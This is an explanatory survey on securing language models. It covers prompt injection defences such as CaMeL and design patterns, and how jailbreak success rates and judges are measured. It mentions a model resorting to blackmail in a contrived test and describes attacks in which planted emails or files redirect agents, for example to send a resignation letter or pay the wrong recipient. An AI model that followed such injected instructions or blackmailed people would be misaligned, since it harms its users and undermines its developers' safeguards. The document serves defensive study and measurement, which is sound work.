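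The $80 attack requires the model's weights and the missing data. A user who can only send prompts to a company's server can't retrain the model this way, so filtering may protect hosted models better than open-weight ones. Even with a hosted model, a user could paste the missing information into a prompt, or the model could find it online. A capable enough model might also work it out from related knowledge. Filtering out information about viruses also makes a model less useful to people developing vaccines.

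Removing a behaviour, as distinct from knowledge, can be surprisingly difficult. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied the example answers that developers use to train a model after it has learned from general text. Another model, the "teacher", often writes these answers. For some sets of prompts, dropping the examples did not stop the trained model from getting dates wrong or resorting to blackmail in a contrived test, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did. So a developer who deletes every example that seems to show a behaviour can't assume that its probability is now zero.

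### What each theorem rules out

| Result | Complete elimination | Class elimination | Bounded guarantee | Hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem and Fred Cohen's proof | Ruled out for a detector that must be right about every program | Possible if the design may reject harmless programs | Possible in principle when memory is limited | Possible |
| Wolf and colleagues | Ruled out if the model contains a persistent, distinguishable bad writer and prompts can be long enough | Possible for a behaviour that has no such writer | Ruled out if the limit allows prompts as long as the formula requires; undecided for shorter ones | Possible, but making the bad writer much rarer adds only a few sentences |
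| Glukhov and colleagues | Ruled out for filters that judge each answer separately, if users know a suitable code or structure | Possible if the system gives only approved answers that are safe in combination | Possible if the limit covers all of a user's answers, across every account | Possible |
| Ball and colleagues | Ruled out for some models behind much faster filters, if time-lock puzzles are secure | Ruled out for disguised requests to those models, if the filter is the only defence | Ruled out for those models, unless the limit is too tight for a puzzle to fit | Possible |
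| Vassilev | Not ruled out; the proof limits what a checker can verify about program length | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Possible, and what he recommends |

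## Prompt injection: no firm line between instructions and data

Under all of the theorems about safeguards, a developer can still limit what a system can do once somebody has fooled the language model inside it. This matters most for prompt injection. A chatbot that follows instructions hidden in an email or web page may only give a bad answer, but an agent, which uses a language model to take actions such as sending emails or making payments, may give away its user's money.

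### Britain's case for a lasting flaw

In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that prompt injection may never go away. The article starts with SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting (which plants hostile code in web pages), older attacks that all work because a system treats somebody's data as instructions. Engineers fix such flaws by forcing the system to keep data and instructions separate, as parameterised queries do.

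A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions and any outside text as one stream of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. David C gives the example of recruitment software that tells a model to score a CV. If the applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model may follow that line. Developers can train a model to favour their own instructions, mark outside text as data or try to detect attacks, but all these methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology doesn't make. The fix for SQL injection therefore can't be used here, and David C sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever find an equally complete one.

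This shows only that nobody has a guarantee. Models may not always be easy to fool, because training could make failures very rare even without a boundary between instructions and data in the design. David C is also writing about current models, and developers might one day build one with separate inputs for instructions and data. That might still not be enough, because although a database can stop a customer's name from affecting the structure of a command, a model that summarises an email has to let the email affect nearly every word it writes.

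Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if it mistakenly uses its powers on behalf of an attacker who lacks them. A hotel receptionist makes the same mistake by using a master key to open room 12 for a stranger who claims to be staying there. The hotel can tell its staff to check identity, and engineers can usually make an ordinary program check who is making a request. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no equivalent check removes the risk.

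Developers should therefore assume that an attack will sometimes succeed, and use ordinary software to restrict what the model can do. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A stranger who emails you can't spend your money, so a model shouldn't be able to spend it while reading that email. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

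### OpenAI's comparison with scams

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which describes an agent that operates a web browser for its user. The company trained another model to attack this agent by trial and error, testing each attempt in a simulation and using the agent's reasoning to improve the next. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

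OpenAI retrained the agent to resist the attacks it had found, but wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The following June, an expert quoted in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) still called it an "unresolved problem".

The comparison with scams is apt because office workers also receive instructions and information in the same emails, and businesses keep running even though scammers sometimes deceive their staff. But an email that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool many others, whereas a scammer has to deceive each worker separately.

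OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) explained how comparing prompt injection to the deception of people had influenced the company's designs. Early attacks were often blunt commands, which newer models are better at ignoring. The most effective attacks now resemble messages used to deceive people. Outside researchers reported one in 2025 that looked like routine office correspondence and worked half the time in a test. To catch such a message, a filter has to detect a lie, often without access to the context.

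OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so other systems limit the refunds. Suppose a shop uses ordinary software to cap its agent's refunds at £500 a day. Even if every attempt to fool the agent succeeds, the shop loses no more than that in refunds each day. The cap doesn't make deception rarer, but it holds however skilful the attackers are.

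ChatGPT has a similar control on information called Safe Url, which is designed to detect when a web request would send something from the conversation to a third party. It then either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for permission.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a stricter option for organisations in February, and personal accounts began to get it in June. Lockdown Mode turns off Agent Mode, file downloads and several other features, and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that no live browsing request can carry a secret to an attacker's website. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning on its help page that hidden instructions can still appear in a stored page or uploaded file and make an answer less accurate. For browsing, this comes close to eliminating one way of stealing data, but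 the user loses many of the features that make an agent useful.

### Safe systems with a confusable model

A more ambitious approach is to accept that attackers can confuse the model and design the rest of the system so that it stays safe anyway. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model. But they think developers can build narrower agents that are both useful and resistant. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs:

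| Design | How it works | What hidden instructions can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if they are in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The agent lists its actions before reading any outside text | Change the content of an action, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools checks each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Make the model misjudge that document |
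| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads outside text | Change what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program before the system reads any outside text | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system turns the user's message into, say, a database query and then deletes the message | Affect the query, but not the later wording of the answer |

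The last design guards against instructions in the user's own message, and the others mainly against instructions in outside material.

David C cites this work with approval. Believing that a model will always be confusable is consistent with believing that a system containing it can be safe. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that developers need this kind of design because a filter that catches 99% of attacks is inadequate against people who search for the other 1%.

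### How CaMeL would pay a plumber

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the dual-model design with a program written in advance. Suppose Anna has an assistant that can read her email and send money. She tells it, "Pay my plumber, Ravi, for the invoice he emailed today."

An ordinary agent would read the email and then decide what to do. If the email contained hidden instructions, they could influence every later decision. CaMeL instead works in five steps:

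1. A planning model sees Anna's request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email without showing it to the planning model.
3. A reading model, which has no tools, finds the total on the invoice. The program can require its answer to be a number.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything calculated from the email inherits the email's label.
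5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy.

In simplified form, the program might be:

```
email = find_email(sender="Ravi", date="today")
amount = ask_reader("What is the total?", email, type=number)
send_money(recipient=saved_payee("Ravi"), amount=amount)
```

In symbols, the planning model turns the request u into a program p = P(u), and only then does the system read the outside text d. If A(p) is the set of all sequences of actions that p allows, then

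for every d, the sequence of actions is in A(p).

The text can supply values and, if the program has branches, affect which one runs, but it can't add a new action. This eliminates a class of attacks, and the guarantee has the same form as the one for a parameterised query.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the paper that introduced CaMeL, describes a flaw in the dual-model design Willison proposed in 2023. The design protects the agent's plan but not the values the plan uses. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document and to take his address from some meeting notes. An attacker who can alter the notes can substitute another address, and the agent will follow the correct plan but send the document to the wrong person.

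The labels and policies deal with this problem. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a sample policy that allows a payment only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted text. If Anna's list of saved payees is trustworthy and the interpreter works correctly, the results for her request are:

| What the attacker tries | Ordinary agent | Fixed plan | Fixed plan and strict payment policy |
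|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Anna's inbox to a stranger | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Pay the attacker instead of Ravi | Possible | Impossible, because the recipient comes from Anna's list | Impossible |
| Raise the amount from £180 to £1,800 | Possible | Possible | Impossible, but the policy blocks the genuine payment too |

Anna could choose a milder policy that asks her to approve the amount. She would probably notice £1,800, but she might not notice £190. If the assistant asks for approval all day, she may also start agreeing without looking. The CaMeL paper lists this fatigue, and the work of writing and maintaining policies, among the reasons prompt injection is "not fully solved". Willison mentions that even a security researcher, Troy Hunt, fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged.

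Some harms remain under any payment policy. For example, if Anna asks for a summary of her email, a hidden instruction could make the summary false and lead her to make a bad decision herself.

The assistant also becomes less useful to her. She can't tell it to "deal with today's email", because the right actions depend on what the emails say. If Ravi's email says the invoice is on his website, a program with no step for visiting the website will fail. CaMeL also checks each action against its policies only when the program reaches that action, so a long task can fail at the end. CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program against some kinds of policy before running it. If the program violates one, CaMeLoT sends the planning model an explanation, and the model can then write a better program.

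### CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. Testers plant instructions in the material an agent reads, then count how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes. CaMeL's designers reported that it "effectively solves" the benchmark. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises their result by saying that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks.

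Later tests confirm CaMeL's security but find a much greater loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with SecureClaw's 59. The testers had to adapt CaMeL to run it, which may have affected its score.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policies, using two language models. Some of the attacked runs did not finish, and the table excludes them.

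| CaMeL setting | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, no policies | 5 of 622 | 67% and 71% |
| Fixed plan with policies | 0 of 588 | 37.5% with both models |

Most of the protection came from the fixed plan, because 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack required an action that a program for the harmless task would not normally contain. In the other 47, the attacker might succeed just by changing a value. The policies also stopped those attacks, but almost halved the number of tasks completed.

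That loss may be avoidable. Garby and colleagues also tested their own agent, Randori, whose planning model can approve a particular use of untrusted data before the agent reads it. Randori completed 65% to 75% of the harmless tasks and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted AgentDojo for systems in which one agent gives jobs to several others. They tried 949 attacks per model in each setting, without any security policies:

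| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Extended CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this benchmark without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show whether CaMeL makes it safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because attackers who adapted their methods in a large competition had some success against every leading model they tried. The main reason to use CaMeL with such a model is that CaMeL's guarantee also covers instructions nobody has tried yet.

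CaMeL seems to reduce usefulness less for better models. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, adding it to each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

### What a fixed plan leaves open

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, the few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all exploited the way agents pass messages. Suppose Anna's main agent asks one agent to summarise an email and then includes the summary in its instructions to a payment agent. The payment agent treats everything in those instructions as a trusted request, including any words that came from the attacker. The system is therefore not secure even though each agent follows CaMeL's rules. The extended version sends instructions and outside data separately, and its interpreter keeps the labels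 attached to the data.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program that anticipates what might appear on the screen. These programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with 4 on AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add a new action but could steer the agent into the wrong branch, for example with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. Policies help little because a click can be harmless or disastrous depending on what is under the pointer.

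Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can also mislabel secret information as public, because it doesn't always account for what a program reveals by not doing something. Suppose a program starts with a public note that Anna is rich and deletes it only if her balance is low. If her balance is high, the note stays and the interpreter still labels it public, even though its presence now reveals something about her balance. Garby and colleagues wrote a computer-checked proof that their own system tracks such cases correctly, although an attacker may still learn something from whether a program finishes.

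Both of Randori's failures came from the same combination of task and attack. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The same case had come up in earlier work on CaMeL, whose threat model excludes it. A defence that tracks where information comes from can block every payment based on such a file, but it can't distinguish a genuine file from a forged one.

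In a similar task, the fixed plan itself failed as a defense. The user asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely, so the planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, which could carry out whatever the file requested. With the policies switched off, the attacker could choose any of those tools through the file.

CaMeL also treats whatever the user types as trusted. If Anna pastes an attacker's text into her request, that text goes straight to the planning model. If Anna is the attacker, a fixed plan will carry out her request, so it offers no protection against jailbreaks.

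## How resistance to jailbreaks is measured

Without a design that rules out jailbreaks, most developers of general-purpose models claim only that their models are harder to jailbreak, and they base this claim on measurements. The most common measure is the attack success rate, which depends heavily on the details of the test. One group of researchers got success rates of 96.0% and 2.7% for the same attack on the same models by changing only how they judged the answers.

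### What the attack success rate counts

Testers start with a set of requests that the model ought to refuse. They apply an attack to each one, collect the model's answers and have a judge, which may be a person or a program, decide which answers count as successes. If there are n requests and the attacker gets k tries at each, the attack success rate is usually

ASR@k = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ J(qᵢ, yᵢⱼ).

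Here qᵢ is the i-th request, yᵢⱼ is the answer to the j-th attempt at that request, and J is 1 if the judge rates that answer a success and 0 if not. The maximum over the attempts is 1 if at least one succeeded.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that, despite its name, attack success rate (ASR) over repeated tries is the share of requests that succeed at least once, not the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose testers try each of ten requests ten times, and 6 of the 100 tries succeed. ASR@10 is 60% if the successes are on six different requests, but 10% if they are all on the same one.

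Attackers who get more tries usually score higher. In 2023 Yangsibo Huang's team reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the team's attack had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. A method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

Repeating a harmful request can work even without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of their unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 fifty times, with settings that made its answers vary a lot, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found something similar with the model's usual settings. None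 of 50 unaltered requests succeeded on a single try, but their strictest judge counted half of them as successes after 100 tries.

Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks on a small open-weight model by changing both so that each could produce at most five answers per request. The first attack's score fell from 64% to 16%, while the second's rose from 32% to 66%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the first attack could run, so the number of answers may not explain the whole difference.

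### The choice of requests and attacks

A safe model will look unsafe if a test includes requests that it may properly answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that Junjie Chu's team had written to break AI companies' rules. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, they judged that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering one and clearly allowed answering two, while the other seven were borderline. If 20 of a test's 100 requests are harmless and the model answers those 20, its attack success rate will be at least 20% even if its safeguards never fail.

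The measured success rate also depends on the mix of subjects in the test. Suppose an attack succeeds on 2% of requests about biological weapons and 60% of requests about fraud. A test with equal numbers of each gives an overall rate of 31%, but one with nine biological weapons requests for every fraud request gives 7.8%.

Most attacks also come in many versions. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) objects that papers typically report the best result and don't list which requests each version succeeded on. If two versions each succeed on half the requests, an attacker who tries both might succeed on anywhere from 50% to 100% of them, and readers can't work out the actual figure.

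### A 1% chance, repeated

As with drug-resistant bacteria, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries, each with probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% after 10 tries, about 50% after 69, about 63% after 100 and over 99% after 500. A patient attacker may therefore usually be able to break a model even if its developer reports a 1% success rate for single tries.

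But a 1% average can hide large differences between requests:

| Chance of success on each try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Almost 100% |
| 2% for half the requests, zero for the rest | 1% | 9.1% | 43.4% | 50% |
| 10% for one request in ten, zero for the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |

A test with one try per request can't distinguish these models. We also can't treat tries as independent when we don't know how hard a request is, because each failure makes it more likely that the request is a hard one. In the bottom row, someone who has failed 50 times is almost certainly working on a request that will never succeed, and the next try has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of working.

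Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built this variation into a forecast. They assume that tries at any one request are independent, but that each request has its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1). If testers have measured the success rate after n tries, the rate after a much larger number N is then about

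ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α,

where α depends on how many requests are very hard. Suppose 70% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.4. After 1,000 tries the formula gives 1 − 0.3 × 0.1^0.4, or 88%. If every request had been equally hard, practically all of them would have succeeded by then.

Using 100 tries per request, the team forecast attack success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The team also found that some attacks' success rates rise faster than others' with repeated tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another after one try but a higher one after fifteen.

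Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that α rises with the number of tries instead of staying constant, so a forecast like Feng and colleagues' will eventually make a model look safer than it is. He tested this on two small open-weight models, using results from 100 tries to forecast results at up to 10,000. His estimates of the share of requests still unbroken were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the beta method's were off by 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. He also found that the few hardest requests determine the results at very large numbers of tries, so with only 400 requests, the end of the curve depends on which hard ones happened to be in the test.

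Both models describe an attacker who keeps trying variations at random. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so the chance of success can rise from one try to the next. It can also fall if the company bans the account or fixes the weakness.

### Judging the answers

People can't read millions of answers, so researchers usually have a program judge them. The simplest programs look for phrases such as "I cannot help" and count every answer without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues compared this keyword method with a trained classifier and with a language model that scored answers against written criteria. They used eight attacks on three small models, with 50 requests for each:

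| Judge | Average of the eight attacks | Attack with the largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 68.3% | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | 20.0% | 62.7% |
| Language model with written criteria | 26.8% | 2.7% |

The attack in the last column ranked first when scored by keywords or by the classifier, but last when scored by the language model. The team read 50 of the answers this attack produced and found that 31 just restated the request, neither refusing it nor helping with it. Leniency alone doesn't explain the classifier's results, because it found no successes for another attack that the language model scored at 37.3%.

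Errors of this kind can make equally safe systems look different. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is on average

ta + f(1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. For the first system, the judge counts 76% of successful attacks (t) and 16% of failed ones (f) as successful, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, t is 90% and f is 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. If a developer reported only the judge's overall accuracy, readers could not tell that the measured rates were distorted in this way.

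Repeating an attack makes a false success more likely. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 3.9% of failed attempts as successes. If these errors are independent, a request that the model never answers has a 98% chance of being scored as a success at least once in 100 attempts.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that automatic judges are unreliable at identifying successful jailbreaks. People checked 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful and found that only 1,437 (22%) were. On a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, four other widely used judges did little better than chance. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate, which could make up to 10,000 tries per request, had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false successes. Having several judges vote didn't solve the problem, because they were sometimes almost unanimous and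 still wrong.

The sample was unusually hard, since one judge had already counted every answer in it as a successful jailbreak, rightly or wrongly. Automatic judges do better on more ordinary samples. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six of them on two sets of answers that people had labelled. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other.

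*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the second set, which contains the 330 answers from GPT-4o mini that remained after removing obvious refusals. People had labelled 73 of them as real successes. The paper's judge, also called JailMeter, extracts the parts of an answer that bear on the request, removes the padding that attacks tend to produce, and then decides whether what remains is a complete answer. It was right 97.27% of the time, compared with between 29% and 81% for eight existing methods.

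Even those accuracy figures can mislead. One of the existing methods identified none of the 73 successes but was still 77.88% accurate, because most of the answers were failures. Another identified 72 of the 73 but also counted 233 failures as successes. Its results would have given a success rate of 92% when the true rate was 22%.

Studies that use the same judging method can also get different results. StrongREJECT is a set of scoring instructions that researchers can give to any language model. Huang and colleagues measured its F1 score at 37.5% on the 330 answers. The F1 score combines the share of successful attacks that a judge finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Mu used a different language model and got 85.0%.

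Researchers also have to agree on what counts as a successful jailbreak. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Huang and colleagues required a clear and complete answer. A jailbreak that produces a confident but nonsensical answer would succeed only under the first definition.

### Whether jailbroken answers are useful

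Suppose a customer tricks the bookshop's assistant into naming the murderer in a detective novel, but following the customer's convoluted instructions makes it name the wrong person. The safeguard has failed, but the customer hasn't learned the ending. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. If it were large, developers could count it as further protection.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much 28 jailbreaks reduced the performance of five Claude models. They used multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, because these have known answers. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

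The jailbreaks lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by an average of 33.1%, enough to reduce a score of 60% to about 40%. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, lost only 7.7% of its score when it could reason at maximum length. Scores fell more on questions that needed reasoning than on questions that needed recall. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least.

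The jailbreak that most reliably got past Anthropic's filters barely reduced the quality of the models' answers. The filters missed 92% to 100% of 25 harmful requests, depending on the model, and Opus 4.6's score fell by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on the jailbreak tax, the drop in performance that a jailbreak causes, to keep people safe.

Multiple-choice questions are an imperfect test of how well a jailbroken model can carry out a long and dangerous project. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6, some jailbreaks reduced its performance on a multi-step task by 40% on average. But this loss generally shrinks as models improve, which is bad for defenders. A 5% attack success rate in 2026 may therefore give attackers more real help than the same rate did in 2024.

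Weak models can also look safer than they are. Huang and colleagues found that attacks sometimes succeeded less often on small models than on large ones because the small models couldn't follow the attacks' complicated instructions.

### Five yardsticks

Three benchmarks from 2024 shaped much of the later research. HarmBench's test set has 400 harmful requests, and a specially trained classifier judges the answers. JailbreakBench uses a language model to give each answer a single overall verdict. StrongREJECT scores a refusal as 0. It rates any other answer from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, and calculates the score as (s + c − 2)/8. In 2025, MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, released an early version of a jailbreak benchmark that measures how much less safe a model's answers are under attack than when people make the same requests directly.

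Other yardsticks measure an attacker's effort or the cost to ordinary users:

| Yardstick | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on a fixed benchmark | How models compare on the same requests and attacks | Attacks outside the benchmark |
| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | How long a skilled attacker who adapts needs | What happens once the method is public |
| Money to a reliable jailbreak | Whether a given attacker can afford it | Skill, and methods that people share for free |
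| Chance of a break in one attempt | The risk from a casual user | Persistence |
| False refusals | The cost to honest users | Whether attacks succeed |

The number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak is the measure closest to the ratings of safes, and it has a similar weakness. The result depends on who the experts are and what tools they have. It also varies by chance, because a team often finds only one universal jailbreak per test. If a team is equally likely to find one at any moment and needs 7 hours on average, one test in ten will end within 45 minutes and one in ten will take more than 16 hours. So when a model lasts twice as long as its predecessor in a single test, the difference may be due to chance.

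Estimating the cost of an attack in money lets a developer compare attacks that use different mixtures of labour, computing and stolen accounts. But the estimate has to account for how many answers the attacker wants. If a jailbreak costs $5,000 to find and 10 cents per use, a single answer costs $5,000.10, but 1,000 answers cost $5.10 each. If the attacker publishes the method, everyone else pays 10 cents per answer.

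Developers can improve all four measures of attack by refusing more requests, so they need to report false refusals as well. Even a low false refusal rate affects many people. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others will block 95 harmful messages and about 5,000 harmless ones. The false refusal rate would have to be below about 0.01% for most blocked messages to be harmful.

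### Why a fixed test wears out

Once a benchmark is public, developers can train their models to refuse its requests and recognise its attacks. Suppose there are 100 kinds of jailbreak, each of which works half the time, and a benchmark contains 20 of them. A developer trains a model against those 20 until the success rate on the benchmark falls from 50% to 2%. If the training doesn't help against the other 80, an attacker who picks at random from all 100 will still succeed about 40% of the time.

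This can happen without cheating. Training a model against known attacks is sensible and may well help against similar ones, but afterward the benchmark mainly confirms that the training worked. Testers can keep some requests and attacks secret, although each published score still gives developers a little information about them.

A better remedy is to let attackers adapt to the defence, as researchers learned with image classifiers. In 2025, researchers found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published language-model defences they examined, many of which had near-perfect reported scores. Adaptive tests are harder to repeat than fixed benchmarks, which use the same attacks on every model. Attackers in 2026 may have better methods than those in 2024, so an unchanged system can get a worse score.

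### AISI's principles and an example safety case

A company can't judge whether a model is safe enough to release from a success rate alone. AISI's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards* sets out five steps for making that judgment. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence of how well they work, plans how to keep assessing them after release, and then makes a case for whether all this is enough.

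That argument can take the form of a safety case, a structured set of claims and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), whose writers included several AISI researchers, presents one for an imaginary company. Its main claim is that the company's assistant doesn't raise the risk of large-scale harm above a stated threshold. In the terms used earlier, this is a claim of hardening with a limit on the residual risk.

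The company first hires a red team and gives it a representative set of harmful requests. For each member, it plots the number of requests they have gotten answered against the time they have spent evading the safeguards. It doesn't ban members who get caught, because that would interrupt the test. Instead, it tells them when they would have lost their accounts and adds to their total the time they would have needed to get new ones, which a separate team measures.

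The company then estimates how the delay affects people who want to do harm. If someone would reach a certain chance of success after time t with an unprotected assistant, and would need extra time e to evade the safeguards along the way, then

P_protected(t + e) = P_unprotected(t).

Suppose a plan needs 200 answers, and a novice can use 10 a day. The plan takes 20 days without safeguards, or 60 if getting past the safeguards adds 40 days. Suppose also that 100 novices start such a plan each year, and that 50 of them would persist for 20 days but only 5 for 60. The safeguards then cut the number who get all their answers from 50 to 5, even though every request can eventually succeed.

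If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, e falls to nearly zero for everyone and the number rises back towards 50. The imaginary company therefore keeps testing after release, buys jailbreaks that are for sale, and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month, by restricting access to the assistant if necessary. In the team's simulation, risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month deadline was short enough.

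The safety case must also justify the test. The red team must be more skilled than the novices, have at least as many resources, and earn large rewards for success. The company can make routine fixes for weaknesses the red team finds, but it must not otherwise train the safeguards on the team's attacks, because the safeguards could become good at stopping only that team. The model must also behave the same way in the test as it would in use.

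Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Nobody knows how many people would attempt such a plan or how long they would persist, and the result may depend mainly on those guesses. The argument also works poorly for harm that takes only a few answers or a few days, because the company would have no time to react. It doesn't cover open-weight models, whose developers can't withdraw access. Its main advantage over a bare success rate is that critics can see which assumption they disagree with and change its value.

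### Comparing scores from different years

Suppose a company reports an attack success rate of 40% in 2024 and 10% in 2026. Better safeguards could explain the fall, but so could a stricter standard for what counts as a success, fewer tries, or the use of old attacks that the company has since trained against. Chance also affects the measured rate. With 50 requests, a rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

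If the tests differ, it is best to run the old system through the new test. When the old system is no longer available, testers can at least rescore its saved answers with the new judge. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such corrections are often impossible because researchers haven't kept detailed enough records.

Drawing on their recommendations and those of Nguyen and colleagues, a reader needs at least the following from both reports:

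- the requests, how the testers chose them, and whether the developer could have trained on them or on the attacks
- the exact system, including the version of the model, its settings and its filters
- what the attackers knew about the defence, what access, skill, time and money they had, and which versions of each attack they used
- the number of tries at each request, when the testers stopped, and how often the unaltered requests succeeded with the same number of tries
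- the definition of success, the exact judge, including its underlying model, instructions and threshold, and how often it disagreed with people about answers from that system and those attacks
- whether the score counts requests or tries, how many requests there were, and how much the score varied when the testers repeated the whole test
- the rate of false refusals on a stated set of harmless requests

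## Whether jailbreak defences have improved

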